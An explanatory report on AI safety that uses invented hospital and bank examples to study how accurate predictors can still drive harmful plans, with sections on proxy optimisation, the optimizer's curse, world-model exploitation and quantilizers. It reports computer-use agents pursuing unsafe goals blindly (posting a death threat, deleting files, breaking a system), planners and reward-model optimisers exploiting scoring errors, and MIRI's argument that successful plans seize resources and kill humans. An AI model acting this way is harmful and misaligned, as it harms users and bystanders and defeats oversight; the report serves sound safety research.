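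Alan Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that his analysis covers only particular forms of influence.

### Choosing between consistent answers

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of answer to the scaffold rather than the predictor. Before releasing anything, the scaffold can query the predictor about what would follow from announcing 0.05, 0.9 or any other figure. If several answers are consistent, it selects one by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. If no answer is consistent, it can release one that comes close, or none.

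In the invented bank, a rule that minimises the probability of a run selects 0.05. An auditor can read this rule in the scaffold's code, which is an advantage over a preference hidden in a neural network. But somebody still has to define the harm, H. Suppose the bank is insolvent and will lose more of its customers' money every month it stays open. If H is a run this week, the scaffold should announce 0.05. If H is savers losing most of their money within two years, 0.9 might be better. Either announcement would be accurate, so whoever defines H is in effect deciding how likely a run will be.

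Bengio and colleagues list low predicted harm and a small gap between the announced and actual probabilities among the acceptable criteria, but they don't say how to weigh one against the other. In the bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, announcing that there is no chance of a run would reduce the actual probability from 0.100 to 0.081. A scaffold that could trade some consistency for safety could therefore publish a false reassurance. Requiring an exactly consistent announcement whenever one exists would prevent this, but it wouldn't help in the congested road example, where none exists. Announcing a 0.50 probability of congestion there gives the smallest gap, 0.40, because the actual probability becomes 0.10. Announcing 0.49 gives a gap of only 0.41, but the road is then congested nine times out of ten. A small error in the predictor's estimate of where drivers switch could therefore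 determine whether the road is usually clear or usually congested.

Withholding the answer can also affect the outcome. If a newspaper publishes a figure for the bank every morning and one day leaves it out, savers may take the gap as a warning. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious option and say that cases where silence is itself risky need separate analysis. Their consistency condition also concerns one answer at a time. If the newspaper publishes figures for two banks, savers may move their money from one to the other, so each figure can affect whether the other is correct.

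*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects to the search for equilibrium in general. It argues that every applied model changes the world it describes, so institutions should stay involved for as long as the model is in use. The bank example partly supports this view, because readers can learn how the scaffold chooses. Once savers know that it always picks the more reassuring of two consistent answers, they may no longer be reassured by 0.05. That would change the function f, and an answer that was consistent when the auditors approved the rule may no longer be.

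## How an accurate prediction leads to a harmful action

Suppose the invented hospital has solved every problem described so far. Its predictor treats actions as interventions, only the scheduler reads the forecasts, and every probability in the scheduler's table is right. The maximising scheduler still removes patients from the waiting list, which seriously harms them nine times in ten.

Correct probabilities can lead to harm in three ways. The stated goal may omit something the manager meant to include, the scaffold may not query the predictor about a harm it could have forecast, or the data may contain no evidence of the danger. A better goal would address the first problem and an additional query would address the second, but the third requires new evidence.

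### Goals that leave something out

The manager wanted patients to get treatment sooner, but G is met whenever recorded waiting times fall. A patient who is no longer on the list has no recorded wait, so removing patients from the list achieves G with probability 0.99.

It would help here to extend the goal so that recorded waits must fall and no patient may suffer serious harm from the scheduling. The table doesn't give each action's probability of meeting this goal, but we can use it to set bounds. For striking patients off, the probability is at most 0.10, because serious harm follows 90% of the time. It is at most 0.40 for the extra clinic and at least 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59 for re-triage. With the same predictor, the maximiser would now choose re-triage.

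The longer goal also leaves out cost, staff exhaustion, and patients who never reach the list because their doctors have stopped referring them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case, in which an objective covers only some of the things people care about.

Their model describes the world by L numbers, called attributes, and human utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits the resources that a state s of the world can use. C also rises with every attribute, so once the limit is reached, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. An AI agent receives a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps raising the proxy's value until it is as close as possible to the highest attainable. The model contains no uncertainty, so none of the losses in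 it come from bad forecasts.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy's value, so the state could not have been final.

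Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement are each at 3 and the other two are each at 6, for a total of 18. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, when all four are at 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each, but the total falls to 14.1.

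A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit:

- For every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u is *compact*. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or below, for any u and any optimisation method. Diminishing returns make the first condition plausible. Suppose, for example, that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that an extra unit of an attribute always takes at least some fixed amount of resources. The first condition then holds if each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility than the last, with the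 gain shrinking to zero.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It doesn't guarantee a loss, because the lowest possible values may be high enough to prevent one. In his example, people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, neither of which can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. People who started with 3 of each lose 1.75 units of utility, but people who started with 2 of each gain 0.25. Compactness also excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail in such cases too.

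Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. For the hospital, the condition would mean that no fall in recorded waits could make up for patients having no access to care, which is hard to dispute. The result applies only in the long run and doesn't show how soon the losses begin. However, one of the scheduler's four actions removes patients' access to care in a single step.

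Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the agent to keep every attribute missing from the proxy constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the agent has to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to revise the proxy at regular intervals. Revision doesn't guarantee improvement if the agent destroys a lot of value for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the safest response to such an agent is to switch it off immediately. If the agent wastes nothing, people can ensure improvement by including the attributes that currently matter most and revising the proxy before the agent has changed much, provided the agent leaves them free to revise it.

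Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, when they use proxies because they can't. He considers a more modest rule, to stop optimising whenever things seem to be getting worse. But that rule depends on somebody noticing the decline, and a manager who judges the scheduler by recorded waits would see its best results just after it had removed patients from the waiting list.

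### Harms that nobody asks about

A scaffold that maximises P(G | do(a)) does not use the predictor's estimate of harm. The predictor returns only the probability of the statement in the query, so its answer to a query about G includes no warning of harm.

Adding a query about H solves this only for the harms that H covers. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose has the same limit, because it estimates the probability of specific harms from each candidate action. Suppose the extra clinic borrows nurses from another hospital's maternity ward, and the predictor, if queried, would give a 0.2 probability of a dangerous delay there. If H covers only patients on the waiting list, the scaffold receives the 0.002 from the table, which is correct but leaves out the risk to maternity patients.

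A broader statement, such as "somebody in the hospital suffers serious harm", brings a different problem, because in a large hospital it is true on almost any day. Suppose its probability is 0.98 when the scheduler does nothing. If the two sources of harm are independent, the probability is about 0.998 when the scheduler strikes patients off. The two figures are close, but the chance of a day without serious harm has fallen by a factor of ten. A guardrail can detect this by comparing each action with doing nothing, but a threshold on the raw probability would block both actions or neither. A long list of narrow statements avoids this problem but requires many more queries. With 50 kinds of harm and 1,000 proposed actions, the scaffold would need 50,000 answers for every decision.

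Some existing agents behave as though they never ask whether an instruction is safe to carry out. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested computer-use agents, which are AI models that operate a desktop computer with its mouse and keyboard. They use the term *blind goal-directedness* for pursuing a user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their 90 tasks fall equally into three types:

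- In some tasks, the harm is visible only in context. One asks the agent to copy the text of a file into a comment on a person's post, and the file turns out to contain a death threat.
- Others are ambiguous. One asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts, and agents that guess from the names can delete all the files.
- The rest have contradictory or impossible goals. One asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them. Another asks for a 20,000-gigabyte partition on the computer's disk. After failing with the ordinary menus, agents tried low-level commands, which sometimes left the virtual computer unable to start.

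The researchers ran nine models on these tasks. They used one of them, o4-mini, to judge whether each agent had intended to pursue the goal blindly and whether it had fully carried out the undesired action.

| Type of task | Blind intention | Undesired action completed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm visible only in context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goal | 87.4% | 28.9% |
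| All tasks | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The rate of blind intentions ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 showed blind intentions in 85.5% of tasks and completed the undesired action in 45.5%. The small model Llama-3.2-11B completed the undesired action in only 17.7% of tasks, but its rate of blind intentions was 88.8%, so its low completion rate seems to reflect limited ability rather than fewer blind intentions. Prompting agents to consider the context or to reflect before acting lowered the rates but left substantial risk.

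The death-threat task is the closest match to an unqueried harm. According to Shayegani and colleagues, an agent would refuse if the same threat appeared in the instruction itself. That suggests the model could recognise the harm but didn't apply that ability to the file's contents. The researchers also describe an "execution-first bias", in which agents focus on how to do a task rather than whether to do it.

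These percentages don't measure how often agents misbehave in everyday use, because the researchers refined the tasks through trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 93.75% of its verdicts on 48 runs, but all of those runs came from GPT-4.1. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

The cause is also uncertain, because these agents don't compare separate estimates of success and harm as the invented scheduler could, and they weren't trained only to predict. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, explains that developers first train such models to imitate human text and then use reinforcement learning, which includes rewarding them for completing tasks with software tools. Those rewards alone could produce an execution-first bias. The study therefore shows that an agent can fail to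 act on knowledge it seems to have, but it doesn't show that agents built from pure predictors would fail at similar rates.

### Dangers that the data do not reveal

A predictor's answer can also be correct, in that it matches the posterior, and still be far from the true risk. In another invented example, hospital administrators have re-triaged patients 200 times, always in summer, without serious harm. The predictor assigns probabilities to two accounts of re-triage. In the first, the season makes no difference. In the second, re-triage is equally safe in summer but causes serious harm 30% of the time in winter, when patients with breathing problems can't wait as long. The second account starts with a probability of 0.1.

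Both accounts predict the summer records equally well, so the probability of the second stays at 0.1 after 200 records and would stay there after 20,000. If the first account puts the risk at 0.005, the posterior probability of serious harm from re-triage in December is

0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0345.

If winter really is dangerous, the actual risk is 30%, nearly nine times the predicted 3.5%. The prediction is still correct given the available evidence. If many hospitals were in the same position and winter was dangerous at one in ten of them, about 3.5% of all their December re-triages would cause serious harm. A scaffold that accepts any risk below 5% would approve all of these re-triages, including those at the hospitals where the risk is 30%.

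Rewriting the goal doesn't help in this case, and the predicted probability of harm in December is still 0.0345. The hospital could learn more safely from other evidence, such as medical research on breathing problems in winter, than by trying re-triage in winter. Ten winter trials without serious harm would lower the probability of the dangerous account to about 0.003, but if that account were true, about three of the ten would cause serious harm.

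Bengio and colleagues leave this kind of harm outside their safety argument, which concerns only predictors whose errors work together to cause harm.

### When most plans that work are dangerous

Incomplete goals become more worrying as the goals become more ambitious. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that for some goals, almost any plan that works would be catastrophic, even if someone picked it at random. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the institute that Karnofsky criticised in 2012. The argument has five steps:

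1. Take all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length, and draw one at random. All that is known about it is that it would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as running a simulation of a human brain at high speed.
2. Succeeding at such a goal usually requires knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things.
3. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes possible threats, because these steps help with almost any goal.
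4. Human bodies, food, air and water are resources, and humans are possible threats because they could build a rival system.
5. Carrying out the plan would therefore very probably kill everyone.

In this report's terms, the first step is planning by conditioning on success, with the weighting over plans as the base policy and G as the ambitious goal. It doesn't maximise anything. The argument would hold even if the predictor were right about every plan.

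MIRI concludes that the danger lies in the plans themselves rather than in anything mysterious about agents. In a LessWrong comment on MIRI's post, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that agents which try to achieve goals are exactly what worries him. The disagreement matters less for a scaffold that automatically executes whichever plan it draws from the predictor, since the predictor and scaffold together act on the world whoever is right.

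The argument depends heavily on the weighting in the first step. Suppose each extra binary digit halves a plan's probability, and instructions for seizing resources take ten digits. Adding them makes a plan 1,024 times less likely before conditioning on success. If the original, safer plan succeeds half the time, seizing resources can at most double its success rate, so the original remains over 500 times as likely after conditioning on success. If the original succeeds once in a million attempts and the version that seizes resources succeeds half the time, that version becomes about 490 times as likely as the original.

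This comparison covers only two plans, but the argument is about all plans. One LessWrong commenter didn't see why lethal plans should dominate the distribution just because only successful plans are sampled. The commenter anticipated the reply that a lethal plan that is more likely to succeed may also have more small variations that succeed. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* gives another reason to expect danger. A plan can specify the pursuit of an outcome in very few digits, but human values are complicated and take many more. A short plan for curing cancer might therefore create powerful agents that pursue the cure without regard for anything else. That seems plausible when the plan has to hand over a huge task to another system, but a plan to open an extra clinic is fairly safe even without any description of human values.

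Mathematical work on power-seeking gives the third step some support. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, start from an earlier result that, in environments the agent can fully observe, most reward functions have a best policy that stays alive and keeps its options open. They then examine other ways of making decisions, from optimal to random. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to many theorems of this kind and questions how much we can learn from them about the risk of human extinction. Showing that an agent would keep its options open also doesn't show that it would kill everyone, so the fourth step needs its own support.

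The ambition of the goal matters just as much as the weighting. As the hospital example showed, conditioning on success multiplies the total risk of harm by at most 1/P(G). Suppose plans drawn from the base policy cause a catastrophe once in a billion times and reach the goal once in a hundred. Then at most one in ten million of the successful plans is catastrophic. For a catastrophe to become likely, the base policy has to reach the goal about as rarely as it causes a catastrophe. MIRI's example may meet this condition, but cutting waiting times doesn't, at least if the base policy comes from human administrators. If the base policy instead produces random strings of text, almost none of which achieve anything, P(G) is tiny even for a modest goal, and the limit is too high to rule out a likely catastrophe.

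### Asking what a human would do

MIRI also claims that current methods will produce AI systems whose plans resemble random plans more than those of brilliant humans, though it concedes that neither comparison describes machine learning well. It argues that people trust everyday plans because the plans are weak or because human brains produced them, and that a powerful AI system's plans would be neither weak nor produced by a human brain.

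In the LessWrong comments, Quintin Pope replied that training a neural network isn't like drawing at random from all the networks that fit the data. Another commenter pointed out that any process for generating plans is random sampling under some weighting. To support its conclusion, MIRI would have to say which weighting applies and how it differs from the one that human learning produces. Others debated whether training on human text makes models think enough like people.

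One of the LessWrong comments makes a more direct objection for systems built from a predictor. The scaffold can query the predictor for how a human would achieve X, rather than for a plan that achieves X, and follow the answer, so MIRI would need to show that plans people are likely to use are dangerous. MIRI's post compares predicting humans to predicting the weather, since a system can model clouds without being a cloud, and says that a successful imitator would probably be an alien optimisation process inside. That is a reason to doubt that the predictor is honest. But if its probabilities are right, as this section assumes, a forecast of a human plan describes a human plan however the system produced it.

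*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) argues that even with an accurate predictor, a scaffold that conditions on an outcome humans are unlikely to reach makes it more probable that the predicted author is a dangerous AI. This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a scaffold asks for the text of a plan that succeeded, and the predictor starts with a probability of 0.01 that an AI wrote it and 0.99 that humans did. Suppose also that a fifth of successful AI plans would be catastrophic if someone else carried them out, and that no successful human plans would be.

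| Goal (invented example) | Success if humans wrote it | Success if an AI wrote it | Probability of AI author, given success | Probability that the plan is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within human reach | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Very hard for humans | 0.001 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% |
| Almost beyond humans | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 99% | 20% |

AI systems also succeed less often as goals get harder, but the human success rate falls much faster, so success at a hard goal is strong evidence that an AI wrote the plan. A scaffold that relied on the predictor's human training data to get human-like plans would probably get an AI's plan for the hardest goal, and the forecast would still be correct. The danger depends on the share of AI authors whose plans are catastrophic, which the example assumes is a fifth. If the share were one in a million, even the hardest goal would carry little risk from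 this source.

The scaffold could state in the context that humans wrote the plan without help from an AI. That excludes an AI author, but it doesn't make humans any better at the task. If only one human plan in a million succeeds, its success may well have depended on luck that the scaffold can't reproduce by following the plan. Asking for a result within human reach gives a better chance of receiving a plan that humans wrote and that is likely to work again, but it limits how ambitious the result can be.

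## How search finds the predictor's mistakes

Real predictors make mistakes, and a planner that compares many actions is likely to find them. Choosing the action with the highest predicted success favours good actions, but it also favours actions the predictor overrates. This can ruin a plan even when G is exactly what the manager wanted.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a scaffold compares 100 actions that would each succeed half the time. The predictor's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the action with the highest estimate appears to succeed about 75% of the time, though its true success rate is still 50%. The highest estimate would average about 65% with ten actions and 82% with 1,000.

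*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest one creates the bias. The effect is smaller when some options are clearly better than others. In the paper's example, the estimates of three options have errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 if the options are equally good and by 0.54 if their true values are 1 apart. The 0.54 comes from *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007), which replaced an earlier figure of 0.22.

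When all the actions are equally good, the one the scaffold picks does worse than predicted, but no other choice would have been better. The curse does more harm when the predictor's estimates are more accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose 50 familiar actions succeed 60% of the time and their estimates have typical errors of 2 percentage points, while 50 unfamiliar actions succeed 30% of the time and their estimates have typical errors of 20 points. The highest estimate will be about 64% among the familiar actions and about 75% among the unfamiliar ones. In nearly nine cases out of ten, the scaffold will pick an unfamiliar action, which has half the chance of success of a familiar one.

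### Why an exact posterior escapes

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior. If true success rates vary around a mean μ with standard deviation s, and an estimate has an error with standard deviation e, the adjusted estimate is

μ + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − μ).

The noisier the estimate, the closer the result is to μ. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar actions, μ is 0.45 and s is 0.15. The estimate for the best familiar action stays at 0.64, but the estimate for the best unfamiliar one drops from 0.75 to 0.56. The scaffold now picks an unfamiliar action less than 2% of the time.

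An exact posterior makes this adjustment automatically. Let S_a be the true success rate of action a, and let D be the data. The posterior estimate is m_a = E[S_a | D]. The scaffold chooses an action a* using only D, so given D, a* is fixed and its expected success rate is m_a*. This holds however many candidates there are, so on average the chosen action should succeed as often as estimated.

But that expectation is an average over the worlds that the agent's prior describes. The next table again uses 100 actions with errors of 0.1 and an agent whose prior has μ = 0.5 and s = 0.1. The prior is right in the first row and wrong in the second.

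| True success rates | Winner's raw estimate | Adjusted estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary around 0.5 with s = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| All exactly 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

With the wrong prior, half of the overestimate remains.

A predictor that only approximates the posterior has the same problem, because the scaffold's choice then depends on the approximation errors as well as the data. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if N candidates are about equally good and have independent normal errors of size σ, the winner looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N). Going from 100 candidates to a million less than doubles this overestimate, but rare, very large errors are more dangerous.

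### Accurate on average, wrong about the winner

Suppose a predictor is badly wrong about one query in 10,000, and a planner uses it to evaluate 100,000 independent candidates. On average, ten of the predictions will be badly wrong, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%.

Suppose the predictor is right about 99.99% of queries, and half of its errors make a plan look worse than it is. Those errors do little damage, because the planner discards the plans. The other half give a success probability of 0.999 to plans that succeed 1% of the time. If no other candidate scores above 0.95, the planner picks one of these bad plans whenever the candidates include one, which happens 99.3% of the time. The predictor is therefore wrong about nearly every plan that the scaffold carries out.

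An engineer who tested the predictor on 1,000 random queries would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a bad error. Making the predictor ten times more reliable would reduce the chance of picking a bad plan to 39%, but a search ten times larger would bring it back to 99.3%. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism in robot planning, where optimisation concentrates on model errors that are rare in the data.

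This limits how much assurance the accuracy results for the Scientist AI can give about an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe their guarantee against confident falsehoods as distributional, meaning that it concerns the share of queries on which the predictor is overconfident. They say that rare queries with overconfident answers may remain after any finite amount of training. Their distribution covers the queries that people and programs will make when the system is in use, so it could include a planner's 100,000 queries. But each query counts equally, whether or not the scaffold acts on the answer. A predictor with one bad answer in 10,000 could therefore meet a strict limit on overconfidence and still mislead the planner almost every time.

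The proof also assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on this distribution. This assumption is harder to satisfy if the search reacts to the predictor's answers, because the search then directs queries to the weak points of each version of the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues' safety argument covers only the predictor. It relies on dangerous outcomes requiring many errors that fit together, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But a planner can select errors that fit together. If it builds a ten-step plan and picks the option the predictor overrates most at each step, ten unrelated mistakes support the same plan.

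### Planners that exploit learned models

The most direct measurements come from simulated robots and navigation tasks. The predictor in these systems is a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what a camera would show after a sequence of actions. The planner searches for the sequence whose predicted result is closest to a goal image.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested the cross-entropy method, a common planner, on published world models. The method samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples 300 more that resemble them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The researchers carried out the current plan in a simulator after every round.

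| Task | Highest success rate during the search | Success rate after 30 rounds | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.56 | 0.39 | 52% |
| Cube | 0.68 | 0.64 | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 0.80 | 0.77 | 7% |

On Wall, where the agent must go through a door between two rooms, success peaked after 11 rounds and fell to 0.28 after 60, while the predicted objective kept improving. The planner found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems but later replaced 64 of those plans with ones that failed. The failing plans relied on position labels in the training data that didn't match the camera images.

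Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. These figures are for plans carried out in full, without replanning.

The same predictor can also be accurate for one planner and badly wrong for another. *What Should World Models Plan Over?* (2026) started two planners from the same 100 states in a cube task and gave both planners' actions to one predictor. The predictor's squared error was 52.71 for one planner's actions and 1.59 for the other's.

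Some planning failures come from incomplete search rather than from exploiting the model. Jia and colleagues distinguish *search failures*, in which the planner never tries a good action that the model would have ranked above the one chosen, from *scoring failures*, in which the model ranks a bad action above a good one. They examined 20 failures in PushT, a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. In 17 of them, the model ranked a known solution above all 900 recorded candidates, so a better search could have helped.

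In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the failures came from scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the cost separated successes from failures at 0.94 when calculated from the real result, but only 0.54 when calculated from the model's prediction. The planner solved 127 of 168 new tasks by averaging the 30 most relevant recorded demonstrations, and at most 87 when it used the model to choose among demonstrations.

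A gap between predicted and actual results doesn't prove that a planner exploited its model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that search in different ways and found that all overestimated their returns by similar amounts (2.05 to 2.19 in one setting). The paper attributes the overestimates to a deliberately optimistic value estimate and finds no evidence that its combination of gradient-based and sampling search exploited the model more than sampling alone did.

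### Learned scores and small tests

Developers of language models ran into the problem when they began to optimise answers against a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people will rate an answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human raters and training smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised answers harder against a small model's score, the large model's score for those answers first rose and then fell.

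In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern there, with quality rising and then falling as N grows.

The optimizer's curse also affects systems that improve themselves. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions on a small test. When the test had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

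Hu and Tang also tried the Bayesian adjustment. In one analysis with 16 questions, the winners' measured advantages were 5.0 points too high on average, and the adjustment reduced the error to within 0.6 points. But over whole runs, a rule based on adjusted estimates didn't reliably produce better instructions than keeping whatever scored highest. Most rewrites after the first were harmful, so there were often few good ones to choose from, even with more accurate estimates.

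### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

One simple defence is to evaluate the winner again with evidence that wasn't used to choose it. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the measured improvement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A scaffold could use a second predictor to evaluate the chosen plan. This can expose a bad plan, but it doesn't find a better one. If the scaffold keeps searching until a plan passes, the second predictor becomes part of the selection and is no longer an independent check.

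An *ensemble* scores every candidate with several predictors. In the example with 100,000 candidates, each predictor overrates one plan in 20,000. Suppose the scaffold takes the lower of two predictors' estimates. If their errors are independent, only one search in 4,000 includes a plan that both overrate. If they share a tenth of their errors, 39% of searches do. Predictors that learn from the same data can easily share errors. An ensemble trained on the mislabelled Wall data, for example, might overrate the same bad plans. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that ensembles and other existing defences have drawbacks, such as extra computation.

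A scaffold can also penalise uncertainty by scoring each action as its estimated success rate minus κ times the estimated size of the error. With κ = 1, the best familiar action from the earlier example scores 0.62 and the best unfamiliar one 0.55, so the scaffold chooses correctly. But it would usually also reject an unfamiliar action with a true success rate of 0.7, whose score would average 0.5. If the predictor underestimates its uncertainty about some actions, the search will favour those actions.

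Uncertainty penalties can help with dangers that the data don't reveal. In the invented winter example, the posterior probability of harm from re-triage was 0.0345, below the scaffold's limit of 0.05. The two accounts of re-triage give very different risks, with a probability-weighted standard deviation of 0.089. Adding this to the estimate gives 0.12, so the scaffold would block re-triage. It would also block it in the nine out of ten hospitals where winter re-triage is safe, and it would miss the danger if the predictor didn't include the winter account.

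### Refusing unfamiliar queries

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Scientist AI could estimate how trustworthy its answers are and reject questions it can't answer reliably. He said his mathematical guarantees don't depend on these estimates, which would be an extra buffer. The estimates help when they show that an error is likely, but not when the predictor is confident and wrong.

Tian and colleagues tested whether measures of unfamiliarity could identify the failing plans. On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predicted result's distance from the training data scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of several other measures based on the prediction scored 0.56 and 0.63. These measures did poorly because the planner had already selected plans whose predicted results looked like success. For 95% of the failing plans on Cube, the predicted result was as close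 to the training data as a real image.

Limiting every action to the range in the training data worked only slightly better. It reduced the share of solved problems that the final plan failed from 52% to 37% on Wall but left it at 16% on Cube. A plan can still combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicts badly. For example, each change to a hospital database might be routine, even though no administrator has ever made the whole series of changes.

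Penalising unfamiliar answers worked better in *From Curiosity to Caution*, where quality kept improving as the number of sampled answers, N, grew. The difference may be that best-of-N only chooses among answers sampled from the language model, while the cross-entropy method keeps shifting its proposals towards those that score well.

Tian and colleagues had more success with a consistency check. They trained a small network to infer, from two successive predicted states, the combined effect of the actions between them. They then penalized plans whose actions didn't match. Success on Wall rose from 0.39 to 0.76, and planning took at most 3.1% longer across the tasks. On Cube, the check raised success from 0.70 to 0.81 even when the planner could replan along the way. The check works because a false prediction often doesn't fit the actions that supposedly led to it. However, a wrong prediction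 can still fit those actions, and the learned network used for the check also makes errors.

Any fixed check becomes less reliable if a separate system learns from its decisions. Bengio warned about this over-optimisation, comparing it to how people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. He proposes training the policy and the check together.

A scaffold can also rely less on the highest score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this in robot models with 75 candidates per decision. The program picked a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. The paper reports a modest benefit, and no single setting worked best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps its candidates close to the actions the robot's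 usual policy would take, which reduces but doesn't eliminate exploitation of the world model.

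## Limiting how far the agent departs from ordinary behaviour

Keeping a planner's candidates close to ordinary behaviour reduces the damage from wrong scores. A designer can turn this into a guarantee by limiting how much more likely the planner can make any action than it is under the base policy. The guarantee doesn't use the predictor's estimates of harm, so it also covers harms that nobody thought to ask about.

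### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent of this kind called a *quantilizer*, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it to a wider audience. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by predicted success, keeps the top fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from the remaining actions in proportion to p(a). With q = 1, it imitates the base policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions the base policy might take.

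In the invented hospital, the top-ranked action is striking patients off, with a base probability of 0.001, and the second is re-triage, with 0.099. Together they make up exactly the top tenth of the base policy. With q = 0.1, the scheduler therefore re-triages 99% of the time and strikes patients off 1% of the time. It succeeds with probability 0.60 and causes serious harm with probability 0.019.

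The limit on harm follows from how the quantilizer assigns its probabilities, Q(a):

- An action entirely inside the top fraction gets p(a)/q.
- An action that straddles the cutoff gets less than p(a)/q, because only part of its base probability counts.
- Every other action gets zero.

So Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action. Let c(a) be the expected harm from action a, which can't be negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

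Σ_a Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ_a p(a) c(a).

Expected harm is at most the base policy's expected harm divided by q. For the hospital, the bound is 0.0031/0.1, or 0.031.

The proof applies to any kind of harm, including harms that the scaffold's queries didn't cover, such as the delays in the other hospital's maternity ward. It also holds if the success estimates are wrong, because errors can change which actions reach the top tenth but can't make any action more than ten times as likely as before.

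No policy with the same bound on expected harm succeeds more often than the quantilizer. If a policy gave some action a probability above p(a)/q, and all the harm came from that action, the policy's expected harm would exceed the bound. A policy that is safe against every pattern of harm must therefore give each action a probability of at most p(a)/q, and the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as this limit allows.

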